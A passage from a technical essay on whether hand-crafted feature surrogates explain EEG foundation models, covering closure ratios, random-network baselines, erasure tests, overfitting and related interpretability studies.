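| All 63 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.814 |

The features that passed the erasure test have the lowest mean closure. The differences are small and the auditors give no intervals, so this isn't evidence that screening lowers closure, but there is no sign that it raises it. The five band powers, which the auditors chose without reference to the networks, beat the screened features in 7 of the 15 model-task pairs.

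The highest mean, 0.827, also deserves little weight. In 14 of the pairings, every family has at least one used feature, so this selection includes the whole catalogue. The exception is CSBrain on the stress task, where dropping three families raised the AUC from 0.706 to 0.764 on 192 test rows. That one result accounts for the entire difference between this mean and the one in the bottom row.

Even if screening correctly identified which features the network uses, it might not raise closure, because the surrogate learns its weights from the diagnoses, and a feature the network ignores can still predict a diagnosis. So the average closure of 79.3% isn't evidence that the right features were selected, since it would have been about the same without the probes and erasures.

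As evidence that the selection matters, the auditors report that closure is 0.05 to 0.15 lower with random subsets of the same size. That would put the mean closure of random subsets at 0.64 to 0.74, which is 81% to 94% of the closure with the selected features.

Such a drop is impossible for LaBraM on seizure detection, where every feature passed, and hard to believe for CBraMod on depression. For CBraMod, a drop of 0.05 would mean an AUC of about 0.962, well below the 0.981 that five band powers reach alone, even though a random subset of 53 features must share at least 43 with the selected 53.

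The random control is weak even if the figures are right, because random feature sets overlap heavily with the selected ones. The auditors selected 43 features on average, and a random 43 would include about 29 of them. Only CSBrain on stress offers a sharp contrast, because six features passed and a random six would usually include at most one of them.

A better control would compare the selected features with an equal number of rejected ones, where enough were rejected. If the rejected features recovered just as much, the surrogate's success wouldn't depend on having the features the network uses. If they recovered much less, the screen would have selected features relevant to the task, though not necessarily the ones the network relies on.

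### The dead salmon argument

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, but the standard analysis had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper argues that research on neural networks has similar problems, since many methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

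It proposes treating every explanation as a surrogate model that has to answer questions about the network. A question can concern what the network normally does or what it would do if someone changed one of its activations. The error of an explanation e is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}), S_e(q))\big]$$

where q(ℭ) is the true answer to question q about the network, S_e(q) is the answer that the explanation gives, and D measures the difference between them. The researcher chooses the questions and how much each one counts, which together make up μ, and also decides which kinds of explanation to allow. The task is *identifiable* if only one of the permitted explanations has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore.

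An example in the paper shows how identifiability fails. A system receives an input X, which is 0 or 1, and copies it to two internal components, A and B. The output is 1 if either component is 1. Someone who observes only inputs and outputs can explain the behaviour equally well with A alone, B alone or both. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are equally simple.

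Intervening on the components distinguishes the explanations. If we force A to be 1 while X is 0, the system outputs 1, but the explanation with only B predicts 0. Forcing B to be 1 likewise rules out the explanation with only A. Only the explanation with both components predicts every output correctly. Adding questions like these can never enlarge the set of perfectly accurate explanations, and often shrinks it.

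In these terms, the closure ratio depends on one question, how well the network scores on the test set. According to the paper, such benchmark questions are identifiable, so the claim that the features suffice for the score is sound. Claiming that the network relies on those features would require answering many more questions.

Restricting the surrogate to a catalogue doesn't provide those answers. In the example with the hum, a catalogue containing only alpha power would yield only one explanation, and it would be wrong. The paper says readers should treat a short list of candidate explanations as an assumption, not a finding.

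### Testing against random networks

The proposed safeguard is to repeat the whole analysis on networks with the same architecture and random weights. If B random networks produce the statistics T₁, …, T_B and the trained network produces T, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes on BERT. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained network, but they didn't do significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the random copies only at the middle layers. The other layers can still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the representations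 of individual words and survives a pass through random layers. Comparing probes only with guessing therefore attributes this information to the trained layers.

If a surrogate is trained on the true labels, randomising the network's weights usually raises the closure ratio, so the features oddly seem to explain the untrained network better than the trained one. This happens because the surrogate doesn't use the network, so its score stays the same when the ceiling falls. In Jeon and colleagues' sleep-staging results, with guessing as the floor, the closure ratio for band power rises from 0.96 against pretrained LaBraM to about 1.1 against an untrained copy. For CBraMod, it rises from 0.80 to about 1.2.

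A high ratio on its own therefore can't show that training gave the network any particular mechanism. The test is more useful for the screening step. The auditors could train an output layer on each of 20 untrained copies, repeat the probes and erasures, and count how many features pass as "used". If the untrained copies produced counts close to the published 648 out of 945, the published count would be weak evidence of what the networks learned in pretraining. The original audit took one to two days on a single graphics processor, so 20 repetitions would take roughly 20 to 40 days.

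The paper also recommends that researchers state what they are explaining, how badly the best explanation fits, and how uncertain the result is. When several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them. For a surrogate, this could mean publishing several equally accurate selections of features. The EEG audit comes close to this because its table includes the scores of the other selections, but its headline result is based on only one.

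One objection is that better methods will fix these failures without a new statistical framework. According to the paper, however, most of the fixes so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical. Another objection is that explanations should be judged by their practical usefulness. The paper largely accepts this, but notes that a test of usefulness can also produce false positives if it has no random baseline.

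*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly argues that features can be understandable without being the only ones that fit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also accepts that a behaviour can have more than one explanation, and examines how seven kinds of analytic choice affect a statement filed with a regulator.

### Comparing answers case by case

The easiest further test is to check whether the surrogate and the network agree on individual recordings. In the example with the hum, they agree on 82% of recordings, the rate that independent errors would produce, so error consistency is 0. This would show that the two classifiers respond to different things, even though the closure ratio is 1.

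High agreement is harder to interpret because it can't distinguish between cues that always coincide in the data, though it can rule out cues that vary separately. If the hum and low alpha power always occurred together, the network and the surrogate would give the same answer every time, even if they used different cues.

### Erasing all the named features together

A stronger test removes every catalogue feature from the network's representation at once and measures how much performance remains. Erasing features one at a time can miss a feature if another can take its place. In the system with components A and B, deleting either one leaves the output unchanged, but deleting both makes the output always 0.

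The audit's eraser isn't suitable for this because the 63 features take up 328 columns, while each representation has only 200 numbers. Projecting out every direction that covaries with any of the columns could leave nothing, and any network would then perform at chance.

Researchers could instead predict the representation from the feature values and subtract the prediction. Suppose the network in the earlier example represents the hum as a number H, which is 1 if the hum is present and −1 if it isn't. The network diagnoses depression when H is positive. Let A be 1 for low alpha power and −1 otherwise. The best linear prediction of H from A is 0.64A, so the subtraction leaves H − 0.64A. This always has the same sign as H, so the network stays 90% accurate. If the network had represented A instead, the subtraction would leave 0 and accuracy would fall to 50%.

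If the network still performs well after the named features are subtracted, it can work without them, at least in the linear form that the subtraction removes. A fall to chance is evidence that the network depends on information in the named features, provided that subtracting an equal number of shuffled features barely lowers performance. It isn't proof, because the subtraction would also remove an unnamed cue that closely tracks the named features. A partial fall would suggest that the network uses both the named features and other information.

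The prediction needs many more training rows than columns, so the test is feasible for sleep staging, which has 71,180 rows, and seizure detection, which has 29,671, but not for seizure type, which has 109.

The edited representations may also be unlike anything the later layers received in training, which could lower performance for reasons unrelated to the features. Training a new output layer on the edited representations would show whether the information is still there. Bricken and colleagues did something similar when they trained a classifier on what their autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

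### Comparing the two on different data

Cues that occur together in one dataset often don't in another. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) warns that explanations tested only on the kind of data they were developed on can create an illusion of understanding.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues demonstrated the problem in small language models trained to predict the correct closing bracket in sequences of nested brackets. They simplified the vectors that determine which earlier brackets a model attends to. With four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions.

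A simplified model can also lead someone to overestimate the original. In another simplification, the model attended only to the highest-scoring bracket. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, this version did slightly better than the original, which was about 75% accurate.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained to complete Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. On these words, simplifying one component reduced agreement with the original model to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. They found no clear gap for more deeply nested Java.

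These experiments used small models and simplified one component at a time, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to EEG. Friedman and colleagues suggest that gaps are smaller when many local cues contribute to a prediction, which may be truer of EEG classification than of matching brackets. However, they built their simplified models from the originals. There is even less reason to expect a surrogate trained separately on hand-crafted features to behave like the network on new data.

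For EEG, researchers could test the network and the surrogate on recordings from another hospital without retraining either. If both lose accuracy on the same recordings, it is more likely that they rely on the same information. If only one loses accuracy, they probably rely on different cues. If neither does, the relevant cues may still occur together at the new hospital.

Researchers can also create a shift themselves. On four of the five EEG tasks, the signal extends to 75 Hz, but the catalogue's spectral features stop at 45 Hz. Filtering out everything above 45 Hz would barely affect a surrogate built on those features. If the network's score fell sharply, the network might have been using the higher frequencies, or the filtered signal might differ too much from its training data. Retraining its output layer on filtered recordings would help distinguish these explanations, because the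 difference from the original training data should then matter less.

### When sufficiency is enough

Someone who plans to replace the network with the surrogate doesn't need to know how the network works. In the hum example, the surrogate would even be an improvement, because it relies on alpha power and would still work at the second hospital. Anyone making this replacement needs to test the surrogate on the people it will serve, but they can ignore the Rashomon effect because they can inspect the surrogate's inputs and weights.

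Rudin gives an example from New York City, where a team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions from very noisy records, some dating from the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Power engineers could also understand and criticise the logistic regressions, and their comments helped the team correct the data and improve accuracy. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that in many domains there is no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

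A surrogate that is good enough to deploy can still mislead a scientist. Breiman warned that conclusions from a fitted model describe the model's mechanism, not nature's. In classifying depression, a surrogate that uses five band powers does about as well as one that uses a much larger set of features, so neither surrogate's weights show which properties of brain activity matter in the illness.

Sufficiency is also enough to refute a claim that a task requires patterns beyond existing knowledge. The five band powers separate the depressed from the healthy recordings in the Mumtaz dataset with an AUC of 0.981, so that task doesn't require a deep network, whatever CBraMod has learned.

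## What a low closure ratio shows

On the seizure-type task, CSBrain's surrogate recovers only 53% of the network's advantage over the floor. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* lists possible explanations for the other 47%: patterns in brain activity that nobody has named, non-linear combinations of known features, and the limits of small or unbalanced datasets. Crude measurement and careless summarising can also leave a residual, and each of these causes leaves different evidence.

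| Cause of the residual | Sign |
|---|---|
| A property nobody has named | Adding the network's representation improves even a flexible, well-tuned classifier on the features |
| Interactions or curves that a linear surrogate can't express | A flexible classifier does better with the same features |
| Too little training data | The surrogate scores far higher on its training data than on new data, and improves with more people or a heavier penalty |
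| Crude measurement of a known feature | A better estimate of the same feature raises the score |
| Information lost in summarising | Replacing the summaries with the original values raises the score |

An inflated ceiling or a small test set can also produce a residual, so researchers should rule those out first.

### Overfitting in the seizure-type task

With the whole catalogue, a seizure-type surrogate must learn 984 weights (328 columns for each of three classes) from 109 training rows. Once it classifies all the rows correctly, larger weights can still improve its fit. Only the penalty and a limit of 120 optimisation steps restrict their growth. The penalty of 0.0001 is very weak, since weights whose squares add up to 100 add 0.01 to the quantity being minimised.

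A classifier trained on the 30 band-power columns alone has a macro-F1 of 0.693, compared with 0.630 for one trained on all 328 columns, including those 30. The larger classifier does worse because 109 rows are too few to learn which columns to ignore. Some of the extra columns add no information. For example, the logarithm of the theta-to-beta ratio is log theta power minus log beta power, so its average over electrodes is the difference between two of the band-power columns.

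A simplified example with two classes shows how costly useless columns can be. Suppose the columns are independent, with a variance of 1 within each class, and the classifier weights each one by the difference between its class averages in the training data. If there are n training rows, half in each class, each estimated difference has an error variance of 4/n. These errors add up over p columns. If δ is the true distance between the class averages, then on new data

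$$\text{separation} \approx \frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + 4p/n}}, \qquad \text{AUC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{separation}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let δ be 1.5, and let only the first 30 columns differ between the classes. With 109 training rows, adding 298 useless columns lowers the AUC from 0.81 to 0.66. With 29,671 independent rows, it lowers the AUC by only about 0.002.

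The band-power score therefore gives a rough idea of how much of each seizure-type gap comes from using too many columns. These figures are recomputed from the published scores:

| Full model | Its lead over the surrogate | Its lead over band power | Share of the gap that band power removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSBrain | 0.314 | 0.239 | 24% |
| CBraMod | 0.169 | 0.073 | 57% |
| LaBraM | 0.070 | 0.007 | 90% |

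LaBraM's residual almost disappears, so there is little reason to search LaBraM for an unknown sign of seizure type. CSBrain still has a large lead that needs another explanation. Part of that lead may also come from overfitting in the band-power classifier, which has 90 weights of its own and the same untuned penalty.

The test set has only 105 rows, and the difference between 0.693 and 0.630 is about seven rows, so chance could account for part of it. But every larger set of features the auditors tried scored below band power, between 0.597 and 0.643.

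### Seizure detection, where rows are plentiful

Band power also beats the full catalogue at detecting seizures, with an AUC of 0.881 against 0.843. If the 29,671 training rows were independent, ordinary overfitting would lower the full catalogue's AUC very little. But the rows come from only about eight people, assuming the auditors divided the dataset's 14 people in proportion to the rows.

With only eight people, the surrogate can learn individual quirks. If one person has unusually strong correlations between electrodes and also contributes most of the seizures, the surrogate may learn that strong correlations indicate a seizure, a rule that fails on new patients. More hours of recording from the same people wouldn't correct this.

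Whether a feature is log-transformed may matter too. The band-power columns are logarithms, but the catalogue also includes the raw variance of the voltage and of its wavelet components. If a loose electrode makes the signal ten times larger, the variance rises a hundredfold and can dominate the weighted sum, while the natural logarithm of band power rises by only about 4.6.

The optimisation may also have stopped too early. Near-duplicate columns slow it down, and 120 steps may not be enough for 328 columns. With perhaps four people in the test set, the difference of 0.038 could also be partly chance. The number of features doesn't fully explain the scores, since CBraMod's 32 selected features score 0.864 and CSBrain's 42 score 0.817.

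The auditors could separate most of these explanations with little extra work. They could choose the penalty by holding out all the data from some people, take logarithms of the skewed columns, and let the optimisation run until it converges. The change that closes the gap between the catalogue and band power would indicate the cause.

### What the catalogue leaves out of known features

With 20 electrodes, the audit's six summary statistics per feature would reduce the 49 features measured at every electrode from 980 values to 294. The summaries show how strong a rhythm is at its strongest electrode but not where that electrode is. Swapping the signals between electrodes would not change any of the 328 columns. Neurologists care a great deal about where on the head slow waves appear, and the networks receive each electrode's signal separately. Part of the residual could therefore be information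 that any neurologist would recognise.

Summarising over time has a similar effect. The auditors computed band power with a single Fourier transform of each recording window, which mixes a half-second burst with the rest of the window.

Keeping every electrode's values would worsen overfitting on the small datasets. A compromise is to average each feature over a few regions of the head, such as the front, back, left and right.

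Several features are also substitutes that take less computation than the textbook measures they are named after. Sample entropy normally measures how often similar stretches of a signal stay similar at the next time step, but the auditors' version compares the sizes of the signal's first and second differences. They also replaced the usual estimates of Lempel–Ziv complexity and coherence.

Their version of the Higuchi fractal dimension may barely work. It takes the average absolute difference between samples k steps apart, plots its logarithm against log(1/k), and limits the slope to between 0 and 3. In a smooth signal, samples further apart differ more, so the slope is negative and gets set to 0. This would explain why the auditors' quality check flagged the feature as barely varying on four of the five datasets. Even though the catalogue lists fractal dimension, a surrogate can't benefit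 from it if its values are nearly constant.

### A sequence of tests

Researchers can work through the causes, starting with the easiest to fix. They should first choose the penalty on validation data, trying values from very weak to very strong. They should then plot a learning curve by refitting the surrogate on a quarter, half and three quarters of the people. If the surrogate's score is still rising when it is fitted on everyone, more data would probably shrink the residual.

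The next step is to train a flexible classifier, such as boosted decision trees, on the same features. Its gain over the tuned linear surrogate estimates how much interactions between features and nonlinear effects of individual features contribute. In the essay-scoring study, a random forest outperformed linear surrogates, although it also had more detailed features.

Researchers can then replace the stand-ins with textbook measures and restore the electrode positions. Finally, they can add the network's representation to the features and refit the classifier. The classifier still includes the features, so any further gain points to information the features didn't supply.

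With little data, a single column containing the full model's log-odds is safer than the representation's 200 numbers, which would cause more overfitting. But if the output layer was trained on the same rows as the combined classifier, those log-odds will look too reliable, so the combined classifier needs different rows.

Here is an invented example with a floor of 0.50:

| Classifier | AUC | Change | Likely source |
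|---|---|---|---|
| Original surrogate | 0.74 | | |
| With a tuned penalty | 0.78 | +0.04 | Overfitting |
| Flexible, same features | 0.82 | +0.04 | Interactions and curves |
| Flexible, better-measured features | 0.85 | +0.03 | Crude measurement and summarising |
| Flexible, features plus representation | 0.91 | +0.06 | Information missing from the features |
| Full model | 0.90 | −0.01 | Information missing from the full model |

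The changes add up to the gap between the original surrogate and the full model:

$$0.90 - 0.74 = 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.06 - 0.01$$

Dividing them by the full model's advantage of 0.40 gives their shares of the residual, which is also 0.40. Overfitting and interactions account for 0.10 each, poor measurement for 0.075 and missing information for 0.15. These add up to 0.425, and subtracting 0.025 for what the features add to the full model leaves 0.40. Based on the tests, the unfamiliar part of the model's advantage is closer to 15% than to the 40% that the closure ratio of 0.60 might have suggested.

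The parts always add up to the total, but each is only an estimate. A flexible classifier may not have enough data to find an interaction between two catalogue features. If the representation already contains the product of those features, adding the representation will raise the score, and the gain will look like missing information.

The order of the steps can also change the result. Suppose strong theta always appears at either the front or the back of the head, and it indicates illness at the front when alpha is weak and at the back when alpha is strong. Neither location nor alpha strength is informative alone, so the score improves only when the classifier has the electrode positions and is flexible enough to combine them with alpha strength. The whole improvement therefore appears with whichever change the researcher makes second. Each part is also a difference between two noisy scores,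 so a change of 0.03 is weak evidence with only a handful of test patients.

### Evolved formulas as surrogates

Boosted trees can show that interactions matter, but they are hard to read. An explicit formula could express the interactions in a readable form. Khorshidi, Yazdanjue and colleagues (2025), in *From Embeddings to Equations*, searched for such formulas with genetic programming, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate formulas and keeps the ones that predict best. The formulas use constants and the four basic arithmetic operations to combine the coordinates of representations from frozen networks for text, images, or images with captions.

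For each task, Khorshidi and colleagues ran the search 30 times and picked the smallest set of formulas whose validation score was within one standard error of the best. They measured size as the total number of operations, coordinates and constants.

| Task | Macro-F1, average of 30 runs | Macro-F1, chosen formulas | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 2 classes | 0.950 | 0.979 | 12,642 |
| Newsgroup topic, 20 classes | 0.776 | 0.810 | 28,915 |
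| Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 0.982 | 0.991 | 867 |
| Photographed objects, 10 classes | 0.973 | 0.991 | 45,331 |
| Matching captions to images, 2 classes | 0.973 | 0.991 | 46,881 |

The scores are high, but the results include no linear classifier on the same coordinates, so we can't tell whether the extra flexibility helped. Two of the caption task's scores also conflict. Its classes are equally common, so a macro-F1 of 0.991 implies an AUC of at least about 0.98, but the reported AUC is 0.933. Either at least one score is wrong or the two come from different sets of predictions.

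Nor does a short formula guarantee an explanation. The one for the first digit class is

$$d_{618} + d_{303} - \frac{d_{12}\,d_{901}}{d_{618} + d_{303} - 1.73}$$

The formula can be calculated without anyone knowing what an input such as coordinate 618 measures. Even with named inputs, a formula with tens of thousands of parts is too long to understand. The method would suit a closure test better if it searched for short formulas over catalogue features and used the tuned linear surrogate as a baseline.

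### Comparisons on electrocardiograms

Electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, are a useful comparison because cardiologists have established measurements for them and large datasets exist. In *Domain-Adapted Fine-Tuning of ECG Foundation Models*, Do, Do and colleagues (2026) trained on about 72,000 recordings to detect six heart abnormalities that ultrasound had confirmed. Their simplest method computed 166 features, such as the timing and shape of heartbeats, and fitted boosted trees to them. The closure ratios below are recomputed with a floor of 0.5.

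| Classifier | Mean AUC | Closure ratio of the measured features |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on 166 features | 0.802 | |
| Network trained from scratch | 0.825 | 0.93 |
| Frozen foundation model | 0.823 | 0.93 |
| Fine-tuned foundation model | 0.851 | 0.86 |

Too little data and missing interactions are less likely explanations here than in the EEG audit, because the training set is large and boosted trees can represent interactions. Lost or missing information is therefore a more likely explanation for the remaining 14%. Do and colleagues reduced the measurements of individual heartbeats to averages and other summaries, which may have caused some of the loss.

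The residual may also include information that clinics already record, such as the patient's age and sex. When Do and colleagues gave the fine-tuned network seven further values, including age, sex and heart rate, its AUC didn't improve. They take this as a sign that the network had already extracted much of this information from the waveform. The 166 features also come from the waveform but don't include age or sex directly, so part of the network's lead might come from estimating these two values. Adding them to the boosted trees would test this.

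*DeepMI* (2021) made a much smaller comparison that is harder to interpret, using ECGs from 148 people who had had a heart attack and 52 healthy people. Hand-crafted features did worse than a network pretrained on other data, but so did networks trained from scratch, partly because they had so little data. The features were coefficients for predicting each voltage from earlier ones, not the measurements a cardiologist would use to diagnose a heart attack. The pretrained network's advantage may therefore come from its earlier training or from the narrow choice of features.

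### Using a residual for discovery

If a residual remains after these tests, researchers can try to find out what it contains. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, did this with judges' decisions about whether to jail defendants before trial. They trained a neural network to predict those decisions from the defendants' police photographs alone.

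The known features were age, sex, race, skin tone, and ratings of how attractive, competent, dominant and trustworthy each face looked. A linear regression on these predicted the judges' decisions with an AUC of 0.586, compared with 0.625 for the network. With a floor of 0.5, the closure ratio is 0.69. Even combined with people's guesses about whom the judge would jail, the known features explained only 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions.

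That left a large part of the predictions unexplained, but the unexplained part could have been error. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore added the network's prediction to the regression on known features, much like the last step in the sequence above. The AUC rose from 0.586 to 0.633, so the network's prediction contained useful information that the known features lacked. Less restrictive regressions gave similar results, which makes missing nonlinear effects or interactions a less likely explanation.

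To find out what the network was basing its predictions on, they trained a second network to generate realistic photographs and used it to alter a face gradually so that the predicted chance of jail rose or fell while the face still looked real. They tested the method on age first. People picked the older face in 97.8% of pairs, and most of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

Fifty-four people each saw 50 pairs of faces that had been altered to change the predicted likelihood of jail. They guessed which face in each pair had the higher prediction and learned the answer after every guess. Their accuracy began near chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. Nearly 40% of them then described the difference as how well groomed the person was.

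Ludwig and Mullainathan next looked for a second feature. They matched jailed and released defendants on grooming and skin tone, trained a new predictor on the matched pairs, and altered faces again. This time people described a wider, fuller face, which the researchers called "heavy-faced".

They checked the new features in several ways:

- **Independent ratings.** Another 343 people rated 32,881 photographs for grooming. Better-groomed defendants had lower predicted chances of jail, and the relationship hardly changed after controlling for the known features.
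- **Real decisions.** Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter. The difference between the most and least heavy-faced quarters was 7 points, also in favour of release. Between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes it was only 4.8 points.
- **Novelty.** Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society didn't already know about these patterns.
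- **A randomised experiment.** Volunteers played the judge, using criminal records and photographs that the researchers had altered at random. They were more likely to jail defendants who looked less groomed or less heavy-faced.

The experiment shows that appearance can influence such decisions, but its participants weren't judges, and Ludwig and Mullainathan don't claim to have proved that the effect occurs in court. Adding grooming to the known features also raised the explained share of the network's predictions only from 22.3% to 23.6%.

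A similar search in EEG would need careful controls before anyone named a new feature. In *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, Cao, Li and Zhu (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on three networks, including CBraMod, using three EEG datasets and three depths in each network. Removing the alpha rhythm from the recordings changed the activity of the learned features, on average, 7.33 times as much as removing an equally wide band at 30 to 34 Hz, which might suggest the networks were especially sensitive to alpha.

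But alpha is much stronger than activity at 30 to 34 Hz, so removing it altered the recordings far more. When Cao and colleagues weakened the larger edit until both changed the recording equally, the average ratio fell to 1.42, and in 8 of the 27 combinations the ratio was no longer above 1. The features that responded most selectively to removing alpha were only weakly related to alpha power in unedited recordings, and the average correlation was slightly negative in 23 combinations. Before calling one of them an "alpha feature", researchers would need to compare removing alpha with equally large edits to several other bands, and check what the feature tracks in unedited recordings.
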